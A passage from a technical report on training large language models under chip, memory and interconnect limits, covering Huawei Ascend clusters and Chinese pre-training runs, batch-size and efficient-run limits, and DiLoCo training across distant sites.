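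Systems with more parts have more failures, and one failed chip or link can stall a whole training step. If 1% of transceivers failed each year (an illustrative rate), one supernode would lose 69 a year, and a cluster of 21 supernodes, or about 8,000 packages, would lose about four a day.

Small delays also add up in large clusters. China Telecom reserved some of each server's processor cores for training so that background tasks could not interrupt it. Throughput rose by 1-2% on 512 accelerators and by 5-10% on 8,192.

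Using the fast network also ties up part of each chip. Hu and colleagues found that a die reaches 95% of the Unified Bus's peak speed only when 24 of its 48 vector cores, which handle calculations other than matrix multiplication, are moving data. DeepSeek had a similar problem on the H800. Hu's team moved the data transfers to a separate copying engine on the die, and their software as a whole shortened training steps by a factor of up to 1.4.

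In September 2025, Huawei announced plans for larger systems. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is due in late 2026 with 8,192 chips on one scale-up network, and the Atlas 960 is due in late 2027 with 15,488.

### Huawei's own training runs

Huawei published two detailed accounts of training on Ascend chips in spring 2025, one for a dense model and one for an MoE model.

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion weights and 94 layers, which Huawei's Pangu team trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. At an estimated six FLOP per weight per token, the run took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

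Huawei reports utilisation of over 50%, close to the 52-54% that dense models reached on unrestricted A100s. The main obstacle was the pipeline bubble, which interleaving cut from 30.45% to 6.8%. The earlier formula gives almost exactly these bubble sizes for eight stages, 16 microbatches and six groups of consecutive layers per stage.

The MoE model was harder to train. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) has 718 billion weights, of which 39 billion are active for each token, so it is about the size of DeepSeek-V3. Huawei's first attempt, on about 4,000 chips, reached 18.9% utilisation. After the team rewrote much of the software, about 6,000 chips reached 30.0%. The main changes were to:

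- separate the expert traffic inside a server from the traffic between servers, and overlap both with arithmetic
- recompute only selected activations, and move others temporarily to host memory
- predict which experts would be busiest and move them between chips to even out the load

Huawei also split the model using eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and only four-way expert parallelism, whereas DeepSeek used 64-way expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism. For a smaller model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei cut expert parallelism to two-way to reduce traffic further.

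Pangu Ultra MoE trails DeepSeek-V3 by more in throughput than in utilization, where it reached 30.0% against DeepSeek-V3's 35-44%. Pangu trained at 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 126 billion a day. DeepSeek processed 273 billion a day with a third as many chips and a model that does nearly the same arithmetic per token.

The two Huawei figures are also hard to reconcile. At six FLOP per active weight per token, 1.46 million tokens a second comes to 57 TFLOP/s per chip. If that were 30% of the peak, the peak would be 190 TFLOP/s, about half that of one 910C die. The team designed the model for the Ascend 910B, a single-die chip about as fast as one 910C die. Long training sequences might explain the gap, since the six-FLOP estimate omits attention's comparisons between tokens. Either way, tokens per second is the safer basis for comparison.

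### DeepSeek's failed attempt

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, after Chinese authorities encouraged it to use them. It could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend chips for inference. Industry insiders blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips, and software that lagged behind Nvidia's.

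The article relied on unnamed sources, but its explanations are plausible. The complaint about links fits Huawei's older 910B servers better than CloudMatrix 384, because pairs of chips exchange data much more slowly in the older servers. The complaint about software fits both, since the low-level communication code that DeepSeek wrote for Nvidia's chips cannot run on Ascend chips.

Huawei's software was still uneven a year later. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running trained models on Ascend chips, found that a popular serving program offered only some of the features available on Nvidia hardware, and that which features it offered varied by version.

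The Pangu runs are consistent with the Financial Times report. Huawei's engineers know the chips and wrote most of the software for them, so their success is weak evidence of how an outside developer would fare. DeepSeek has since returned to the idea of training on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which cites a Chinese newspaper's unnamed industry sources and describes a plan rather than a finished run.

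### What developers trained on Chinese chips in 2026

Many announcements about models "trained on Chinese chips" concern inference or fine-tuning, which are less demanding than pre-training. Inference needs the least communication between chips of the three. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, adjusts an already trained model and usually takes far less computation than pre-training.

The fine-tuning run in *SLAI T-Rex* adjusted every weight of DeepSeek-V4-Flash but processed at most 840 million tokens, about one-sixteen-thousandth of what Pangu Ultra saw in pre-training. It had only 800 steps of 128 sequences, each up to 8,192 tokens long. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the team did similar work on that model with about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Such runs show that the chips can hold and update a very large model,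 but not that a cluster can run for months without trouble.

In mid-June 2026, Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that nobody was known to have pre-trained one of China's top models on domestic chips. Two weeks later, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, an MoE model with 1.6 trillion weights, 48 billion of them active on average. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, describes pre-training on more than 35 trillion tokens without ever returning to an earlier checkpoint.

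Meituan did not name its chip supplier, but Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, notes that the company used Huawei's communication library, which suggests it trained on Ascend chips.

Meituan presented LongCat-2.0 as China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware, but China Telecom and Huawei had published *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) six months earlier. That report covers models of 105 billion to over a trillion parameters, trained entirely on Ascend chips.

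These are the main pre-training runs:

| Model | Developer | Published | Weights (billions) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 135, dense | 8,192 Ascend |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | May 2025 | 718 | about 6,000 Ascend |
| TeleChat3-MoE | China Telecom | December 2025 | 105 to over 1,000 | Ascend |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | 1,600 | about 50,000, supplier unnamed |
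| Xing 4 | China Telecom | November 2026 | 285 | 8,192 Ascend 910C |

China Telecom is now training a version of Xing 4 with a trillion weights. Training runs on other Chinese chips have so far been smaller. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 Hygon K100s, which together have the peak 16-bit speed of about 44 H100s.

LongCat-2.0 is the best evidence that a company other than Huawei can pre-train a very large model on Chinese chips. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, a report for the Chinese site DoNews, gives a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day on 50,000 chips. The same six-FLOP shortcut puts the three MoE runs with published throughput on a common scale:

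| Run | Chips | Tokens per chip per second | TFLOP/s per chip | TFLOP/s, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 1,540 | 343 | 700,000 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascends | 240 | 57 | 340,000 |
| LongCat-2.0 | about 50,000, unnamed | 230 | 67 | 3,300,000 |

Meituan's cluster did nearly five times as much useful arithmetic as DeepSeek's, with about 24 times as many chips. If each chip had matched the useful rate of DeepSeek's H800s, Meituan would have needed fewer than 10,000. Part of the difference comes from the H800's faster arithmetic and 8-bit mode, and part from Meituan's lower utilisation. If Meituan's chips had the same peak speed as one 910C die, their useful rate of 67 TFLOP/s per chip would be 18% of peak.

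The cluster's total speed matters more for what Meituan could attempt. Pre-training on 35 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, which Meituan's cluster could finish in about five weeks at its steady speed. DeepSeek's cluster would take about five months.

Keeping so many chips running took a lot of engineering. According to 杨, Meituan automated recovery and let runs continue with more or fewer chips, which cut its average daily failure rate by more than 70%.

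Peak matrix speed can also be a poor guide to how an Ascend chip performs in practice. China Telecom timed one layer's forward pass on sequences of about 262,000 tokens. Of the 115 milliseconds of calculation, 60 went to training and running an index that selects which earlier tokens to attend to, while combined matrix multiplication and communication steps took only 22. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes the 910C's vector arithmetic and HBM bandwidth as weaker than its matrix units.

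### How scarce memory limits the supply of chips

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so Huawei's HBM supply limits how many 910Cs it can finish, however many dies it has. Foreign makers supplied nearly all of China's HBM until American export rules cut off direct sales in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Once that stock runs out, production depends on Chinese memory makers.

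*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading memory-chip maker, planned to begin producing HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. Only 20-30% of CXMT's chips worked, compared with about 70% at the South Korean company SK Hynix, so CXMT would have to make about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips to get the same number of working ones.

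The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun production in small quantities, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as of late November 2026. Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it, so outside estimates of its supply are unreliable.

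Scarce memory also slows each chip. The 910C's eight stacks deliver 3.2 TB/s, while the eight newer stacks on a B200 deliver 8 TB/s. A maker that cannot buy the newer stacks must accept lower bandwidth or fit more stacks per chip, which uses up its supply faster.

Huawei could also put four memory stacks on each 910C instead of eight. The same supply of stacks would then be enough for twice as many chips, but each would have 64 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. The minimum microbatch that keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy would double from about 470 tokens to about 940. The chips would have more arithmetic speed in total but no more memory or memory bandwidth, and a model of a given size would be spread over twice as many of them, with more traffic on the links.

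Chinese developers still describe computing power as their main shortage. In December 2026, Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) in the state-owned Global Times.

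## Which model sizes and architectures become impractical?

Too little memory, slow links or too few chips can put a model out of a developer's reach in three ways:

- The model does not fit, because the chips have too little memory for its weights, optimiser state and activations.
- The model fits but the run costs too much, because the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.
- No number of chips can finish the run in time, because part of the work has to happen in sequence.

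### Memory or time?

Memory rarely determines how many chips a developer needs to train a new model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the Chinchilla rule (Hoffmann et al., 2022), under which a dense model makes the best use of a given amount of arithmetic if it trains on about 20 tokens per weight. Each token takes about six FLOP per weight, so training a dense model with N weights takes about 120 × N² FLOP, while its memory needs grow only in proportion to N.

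A 90-day run on H100s at 40% utilisation needs as many chips for arithmetic as for memory when the model has about 4 billion weights, which fit on a single chip. Larger dense models need more chips to finish in 90 days than to fit in memory. The table compares two models trained on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3.

| Model | H100s needed to hold 12 bytes per weight | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
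|---|---|---|
| Dense, 405 billion weights | 61 | 11,800 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | 101 | 1,200 |

Training for much longer than 90 days is unattractive. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely last longer than six months, because the hardware and software may be out of date by the end. Memory matters more to groups that only want to adapt an existing model.

### Critical batch size

Chips can split a batch, but they cannot work on two successive updates at once, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. To use more chips on the same training data, a developer has to put more tokens into each update and make fewer updates. This works well up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens do not make the gradient noticeably more accurate.

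Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives the equation with which McCandlish and colleagues described this trade-off in 2018:

(K ÷ K_min − 1) × (D ÷ D_min − 1) = 1

K_min is the fewest updates a run can take to reach a given prediction error, and D_min is the fewest tokens. The critical batch size is D_min ÷ K_min. At that batch size, a run needs twice the minimum of each. With a batch ten times larger, it needs 1.1 times K_min updates and 11 times D_min tokens, which is 45% fewer updates but 5.5 times as much arithmetic as at the critical batch size.

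Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took copies of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, saved at different points in training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably increase the error. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. They then trained a 1-billion-weight model with a small batch at first and a larger one later. This run needed 43% fewer updates than the original and ended with a slightly lower error.

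The critical batch size depends more on the amount of training data than on the size of the model. Schaipp fitted a formula to hundreds of small runs of dense models and found that the best batch size is about 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 14.8 trillion training tokens, this gives 19 million. This extrapolates far beyond those runs, but the exact value matters little because batch sizes within a roughly fourfold range wasted at most 5% of the arithmetic.

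DeepSeek went further with V3, whose throughput and step time imply about 63 million tokens per update. A sparse design makes such large batches easier, as Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) explain in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. Each expert receives only a small share of the batch, about 2 million tokens in V3's case, and only the parts that all tokens share have to handle the full batch.

The optimiser also affects how efficient training is with large batches. Khona and colleagues at Nvidia trained models of up to 72 billion weights with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Training became less efficient at large batch sizes with the usual AdamW (a variant of Adam), but not with the newer optimisers Muon and SOAP.

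### The limit from sequential work

Layers must also run in sequence, because each needs the output of the one before. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, an update takes at least 4 × L sequential multiplications, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass for each of the L blocks.

Each matrix multiplication takes some minimum time, however small the matrices are. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a floor of about 4.5 microseconds on an A100 and doubled it to allow for network delays. With 100 blocks and 9 microseconds per multiplication, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months leave time for 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens per update and 20 tokens per weight, the largest possible model has about 430 trillion weights, and training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. More chips would not raise this limit.

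DeepSeek-V3's updates took thousands of times longer than this minimum, so compute-constrained actors are far from this limit. Developers could also move the limit by using larger batches, fewer layers, or fewer than 20 training tokens per weight, though training on fewer tokens would give them a worse model for the same amount of arithmetic.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance a model would lose if it had fewer layers. Their formula, fitted to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, puts the number of layers at about 3.67 × (weights in millions)^0.27. It gives 96 layers for GPT-3, which has 96, and 89 for Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which has 94. For V3, it gives 63 layers based on the 37 billion weights used per token, and the model has 61. Developers evidently choose similar depths, but that does not show that those depths are necessary.

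### The largest efficient run

Long before the limit from sequential work, chips start to wait for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate where this begins by treating each eight-GPU server as a single large chip:

1. If each server needs a tile of d' by d' numbers to stay busy, at most d_ff × d_model ÷ d'² servers can share a block.
2. The pipeline can have at most one stage per block, or L stages.
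3. A zero-bubble pipeline of L stages needs about 2 × L microbatches. If each microbatch needs at least b' tokens, a dense model's batch of b tokens is enough for b ÷ (2 × L × b') copies of the model.
4. Multiplying the three results gives the largest number of servers that can work without waiting, which grows in proportion to the number of weights.

The arithmetic grows with the square of the number of weights, so a large enough model needs more servers than can stay busy. Setting the two equal gives

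largest efficient run, in MACs = (b × C × t ÷ (L × d'² × b'))² ÷ (960 × E)

C is the server's speed in MACs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. E is the number of experts per block, which is 1 for a dense model. Each token uses one expert per block.

For servers with eight H100s, C is 3.96 × 10^15, d' is 26,400 and b' is 591. With 4 million tokens per batch, 100 blocks and 90 days, the run comes to 9.3 × 10^27 MACs, or about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. It would train a dense model with 12 trillion weights on 2.4 million H100s. At the rental price of $3.50 an hour per H100 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote for 2024, it would cost about $18 billion.

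They also ran a fuller simulation, which searches for the best way to split each model. They put the limit where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain:

| Chips, in eight-GPU servers | Dense models (FLOP) | Sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 (2020) | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 (2022) | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |

The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed increased more than its link speed. The simulation ignores chip failures, so real limits are probably lower.

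Larger runs are still possible but less efficient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do about five times as much work, at about twice the cost per FLOP. A rich laboratory might accept that, but a developer limited by its budget probably would not.

### How much link speed matters

The tile side d' is proportional to arithmetic speed divided by link speed, and the formula contains its fourth power. The minimum microbatch b' is proportional to arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth, and the formula contains its square. Small hardware changes therefore move the limit a lot:

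| Change to the H100 server | Effect on the limit | New limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Network between servers half as fast | ÷ 16 | 1 × 10^27 |
| Memory bandwidth half as fast | ÷ 4 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Arithmetic half as fast | × 16 | 3 × 10^29 |
| All three half as fast | ÷ 4 | 5 × 10^27 |

Slower arithmetic raises the limit, because the links can then keep up with a smaller tile. For Nvidia's H20, the formula gives a limit so high that delays would be the first obstacle. However, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would take at least 17 million H20s.

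Faster links have diminishing returns for the same reason. In the simulation, connecting all H100s at NVLink speed raised the limit for dense models 20-fold, to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, much less than the fourth power alone would suggest. Cutting delays tenfold as well raised the limit to 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

The formula is also sensitive to batch size, which it squares. Schaipp's formula, extrapolated to the 250 trillion tokens of a run at the limit, gives a batch of about 94 million tokens, close to the largest that Khona and colleagues tested. When Epoch AI recalculated the limit with a similar batch-size rule from Zhang and colleagues (2024), the limit rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The figure of 10^28 is therefore uncertain by a factor of 100 or more.

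### Does slower NVLink matter?

The formula leaves out NVLink and depends on the network between servers, which is as fast for H800s as for H100s. It therefore doesn't show whether the H800's slower NVLink has any effect.

The H800's slower NVLink matters little for very large runs. Each server would work on a tile of 26,400 by 26,400 numbers. Eight H800s sharing that tile would spend about 63% as long sending data over NVLink as doing arithmetic, compared with 22% for eight H100s. Neither server would have to wait for NVLink as long as sending overlaps with arithmetic.

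Dense-model runs of up to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP can keep all their tensor-parallel traffic on NVLink. With the same batch and depth as before, a pipeline of 100 single-block stages can have about 34 copies, which together use 3,400 servers, or 27,000 H100s. At peak speed, these would reach that total in 90 days without splitting any block between servers.

The runs on export-limited or Chinese chips described earlier were all well below 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Whether slow NVLink delays such a run depends on the model's width. By the one-sided formula given earlier, eight H100s can share a block without waiting if its feed-forward width is at least about 10,000. Eight H800s, at the 160 GB/s that DeepSeek achieved, need a width of about 29,000. Khona and colleagues trained a dense model with 8 billion weights and a feed-forward width of 21,504, so eight H100s could share its blocks without waiting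 but eight H800s could not. However, a model that small fits on two chips, so its developer would not need to split it eight ways. Slower NVLink causes the most delay when a model is too large for a few chips but too narrow to split efficiently.

### The largest runs in 2026

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The estimated limit of 2 × 10^28 is about 20 times the GPT-6 Astra figure. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, so leading laboratories could reach the limit in about two years.

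Compute-constrained actors are much further from the limit. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, one of the largest runs on Chinese chips, took about 10^25 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

An earlier Epoch AI summary estimated that the largest site at the time had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. A site with 7% of that could do about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Colossus 2 has since become the largest site, so Horinger's true figure is probably higher, but it would have to be more than 100 times higher to reach the limit on the size of an efficient run. The number of chips therefore constrains these developers more than that limit does.

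### Sixteen million graphics cards from 2012

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, used the same simulation to test the limits of training on weak chips, with the GTX 580, a consumer graphics card with 3 GB of memory, as their example. In 2012, researchers used two of these cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model.

The largest efficient three-month run on GTX 580s would have used 10^26 FLOP, which Erdil and Besiroglu compare to GPT-4. It would have taken 16 million cards, arranged as 1,024 copies of the model with 32 pipeline stages and 512-way tensor parallelism. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost $5 billion, compared with roughly $400 million for the chips that trained GPT-4.

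The result is plausible because GTX 580s do arithmetic slowly enough that their slow connections can still keep them busy. An H100 does arithmetic about 625 times as fast, and to stay busy it must do nearly 20,000 FLOP for each byte it sends over a standard network card, while a GTX 580 needs to do only about 3,200. The cards would also have had enough memory, since the 16,384 that share a copy of the model have 49 TB in total, and a dense model of the right size for 10^26 FLOP, about 900 billion weights, needs about 15 TB.

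Nobody has tried anything like this, and several of the hardware figures, including the delays, are guesses. The simulation also assumes that no card ever fails. If 1% of the cards failed each year, one would fail about every three minutes. The example still shows that a developer with weak chips first needs more chips and more money, and only much later reaches a limit on size. That limit is about 200 times lower for the GTX 580 than for the H100.

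The H800 is the opposite case, with fast arithmetic and slow links, so it is harder to keep busy.

### A dense model on DeepSeek's cluster

Zhao and colleagues estimate that a dense model with 405 billion weights needs about ten times as much arithmetic per token as V3, but arithmetic is only part of what such a model requires.

Suppose a developer trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s with the same 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The cluster could hold 16 copies of the model, each with 16 pipeline stages and eight-way tensor parallelism inside each server, and could use 4 million tokens per update. The table shows how many days each part of the hardware would need if it ran without interruption. The estimates use peak 16-bit arithmetic speed and the link speeds DeepSeek achieved.

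| Part of the work | Dense, 405 billion weights (days) | DeepSeek-V3 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 207 | 21 |
| Sending over NVLink | 121 | up to 10 |
| Sending over network cards | 14 | up to 21 |

About two-thirds of the dense model's extra burden is arithmetic, and nearly all the rest is tensor-parallel traffic on NVLink. V3 sends at least as much traffic through the network cards as the dense model does, and its sending time is much closer to its computing time than the dense model's is.

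The slow NVLink is a smaller problem for the dense model than the table may suggest. With the H100's NVLink, sending would take 43 days instead of 121, but the arithmetic would still take 207. If all sending overlapped with arithmetic, faster links would save no time. Real runs are slower than either case, which is why the earlier estimate was 18 months.

The developer could try to avoid NVLink by giving each chip a whole layer, in a pipeline of 126 stages. A zero-bubble schedule would then need 251 microbatches per copy of the model. With one sequence of 4,096 tokens per microbatch and 16 copies, each update would use about 16 million tokens, close to the critical batch size that Merrill and colleagues measured. But each chip would hold 51 GB of weights, gradients and optimiser state. Even if it stored only its layer's inputs and recomputed the rest, the waiting microbatches would take up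 to another 34 GB, bringing the total to as much as 85 GB, more than an H800's 80 GB.

A developer with few chips but enough memory and software expertise should therefore prefer a sparse model, as DeepSeek did. The comparison does not show that the two models would be equally good after training on the same number of tokens, though Zhao and colleagues report that sparse models match or beat dense ones with about a tenth of the arithmetic.

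### Wide, deep, sparse and long-context models

Making a model deeper and narrower can increase its communication and memory needs even when the number of weights stays the same. Halving both widths of the simplified GPT-3 and using four times as many blocks leaves the number of weights and the arithmetic per token unchanged, but it doubles tensor-parallel traffic, because there are four times as many exchanges and each is half as large. On H800s at the speed DeepSeek achieved, the number of chips that can share a block without waiting falls from 12 to 6, fewer than the eight in a server. Stored activations also roughly double, and the formula's largest efficient run falls to a sixteenth of its previous size, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the depth.

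A wider, shallower model has the opposite advantages and would suit a developer with slow links better, but nobody has published enough tests to say how much quality it would lose.

Long training sequences strain memory and arithmetic instead. In V3's run, which used sequences of 4,096 tokens, comparisons between tokens were about a ninth of the arithmetic. They take more of it per token as sequences get longer. With the same design, sequences of 32,768 tokens would take about 1.8 times as many FLOP per token, and sequences of 131,072 tokens about 4.5 times as many. Newer designs skip many of the comparisons, but choosing which to skip takes time, as China Telecom found on Ascend chips.

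A model as wide as GPT-3 would also store about 55 GB of activations per layer for one sequence of 131,072 tokens, even if it recomputed the attention scores. A batch of 4 million tokens contains only 32 such sequences. A zero-bubble pipeline with 16 stages needs 31 microbatches, so the batch could supply only one copy of the model. To use more chips, the developer would have to split individual sequences, which would add traffic to every attention step. Developers largely avoid these problems by using shorter sequences for most of training.

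The table rates how badly each hardware shortage affects each model shape. Entries marked "measured" are based on real training runs, and those marked "theory" are based on formulas or simulations.

| Model shape | Slow scale-up links | Slow scale-out links | Small memory | Few chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, dense | Minor: wide layers give chips enough arithmetic per byte (theory) | Minor if tensor parallelism stays inside servers; older runs reached 52-54% utilisation (measured) | Moderate: a run with 530 billion weights reached 54% after recomputing some activations (measured) | Severe: about ten times V3's arithmetic per token (theory) |
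| Deep, narrow | Severe: twice the tensor-parallel traffic in the example (theory) | Moderate: long pipelines need many microbatches (theory) | Moderate: about twice the stored activations in the example (theory) | Minor: total arithmetic is the same (theory) |
| Highly sparse | Moderate: forwarding tokens used up to 15% of each H800's processor blocks (measured) | Severe without special software: V3's sending took as long as its computing before overlap (measured) | Severe: about 16 times as much memory per FLOP as a dense model (theory) | Minor: V3 took 54 days on 2,048 H800s (measured) |
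| Long context | Moderate: chips that share a sequence exchange more data (theory) | Moderate: few sequences per batch limit copies and pipeline stages (theory) | Severe: 55 GB per layer in the example (theory) | Severe for very long sequences: 4.5 times the arithmetic at 131,072 tokens (theory) |

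## Which parts of training can run over slow links or on slower chips?

A developer short of chips can pool chips across different buildings or cities, or buy chips that are slow at arithmetic but easier to get, such as Nvidia's H20. Pooling works for pre-training if the sites exchange data far less often than chips in one data centre do. The H20 is poorly suited to pre-training but works well for much of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

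### Why plain data parallelism fails over the internet

Data parallelism is the usual starting point for distant sites because copies of the model exchange gradients only once per update, but even that is far too much traffic for an ordinary internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the delay for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Each site has to send and receive 671 billion gradients per update, which at 32 bits each comes to 43 trillion bits. At 60 Mbit/s, a typical home upload speed, that takes about eight days, compared with 20 seconds per update in V3's actual training. V3 needed about 235,000 updates, so the run would last roughly 5,000 years.

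A better connection does not rescue the plan. With 16-bit gradients and a 1 Gbit/s line, the run would still take about 160 years.

### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a version of data parallelism for "islands" of chips with poor connections between them. The name stands for distributed low-communication training, and most later work on distant sites builds on it. One round goes as follows:

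1. Every site starts from the same weights and has its own share of the data.
2. Each site makes H ordinary updates (30 to 500 in the runs below) without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
4. The sites average these differences, which is their only exchange in the round.
5. Each site uses the average to update the starting weights. This outer update has momentum, meaning that it also continues part of the way in the direction of earlier outer updates.
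6. The result becomes the starting point for the next round.

The exchange in step 4 is as large as an ordinary gradient exchange but happens only once every H updates, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. With H at 500, the 5,000-year run would shrink to about 11 years.

The first tests used eight sites, 500 updates per round and models of 60 million to 400 million weights. For the 150-million-weight model, Douillard and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on the same amount of data. They measured perplexity, a score for prediction error where lower is better:

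| Method | Perplexity | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism with a batch eight times larger | 15.30 | 1 |
| DiLoCo, eight sites | 15.02 | 1 |
| Eight times as many ordinary updates, one after another | 14.72 | 8 |

DiLoCo beat data parallelism here, but the baseline was weak. All three rows use the same amount of arithmetic, and the last row shows that neither parallel method made full use of it. Communicating less often also slightly reduced quality, with perplexity 2.9% higher at 1,000 updates per round than at 50.

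### What each extra site costs

The sites' models drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on models of up to 10 billion weights, with 30 updates per round. The table gives the change in prediction error compared with data parallelism.

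| Weights | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These small percentage differences in prediction error correspond to large differences in training arithmetic, because error falls very slowly as models grow. In Charles and colleagues' fit for data parallelism, error falls with the number of weights to the power 0.0953, and training arithmetic grows with the square of the number of weights. By that rule, making up for a 1.1% higher error takes about 26% more arithmetic, and making up for a 3.9% higher error takes 2.2 times the original amount.

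Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. The table mostly supports this, although with four sites the penalty stayed at about 0.3% from 2.4 billion weights to 10 billion. They tuned the smaller models extensively but only predicted the settings for the larger ones, which may explain why the penalty did not shrink.

Epoch AI estimates from the same data that going from one site to eight causes a 1.5-fold loss of training compute. If every further eightfold increase caused the same loss, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre. Nobody has tested that, and the extrapolation starts from only eight sites.

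Part of the loss occurs because averaging the sites' updates shrinks them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) found that the differences computed by separate sites point in nearly perpendicular directions. The average of M perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, so with 16 sites the outer update is only about a quarter as long as it should be. The team averaged the lengths and directions separately and then recombined them, which raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 with 16 sites.

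### Streaming and compression

DiLoCo lowers the total traffic but not its peak, because the sites still have to send every weight at once while their chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

- The sites exchange one fragment of the model at a time, such as a few layers, on a staggered schedule.
- They keep training while a fragment is in transit, and merge it in a few updates later.
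- They send the differences as 4-bit numbers.

In their simulation of models with 1 billion to 100 billion weights, links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s were fast enough to keep chips computing 95% of the time, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The required link speed can even fall as the model grows, because each update takes longer and leaves more time for sending data.

The method takes more memory because each site stores the last shared weights and the outer momentum as well as its own weights and optimiser state, for a total of 20 bytes per weight instead of 12. Most of the extra data can stay in host memory, because the chips need only one fragment of it at a time. For a model of 100 billion weights, the additional HBM is then about 2%.

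The three changes also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of the overlap without the fragments on a model of 1.5 billion weights. Training diverged after about 900 updates with one group of settings and about 500 with another, and the paper concludes that the fragments are crucial for stability.

Compression also has a limit. When the Decoupled DiLoCo Team cut the differences from 16 bits to 4, the error rose by 0.09%. At 2 bits it rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%.

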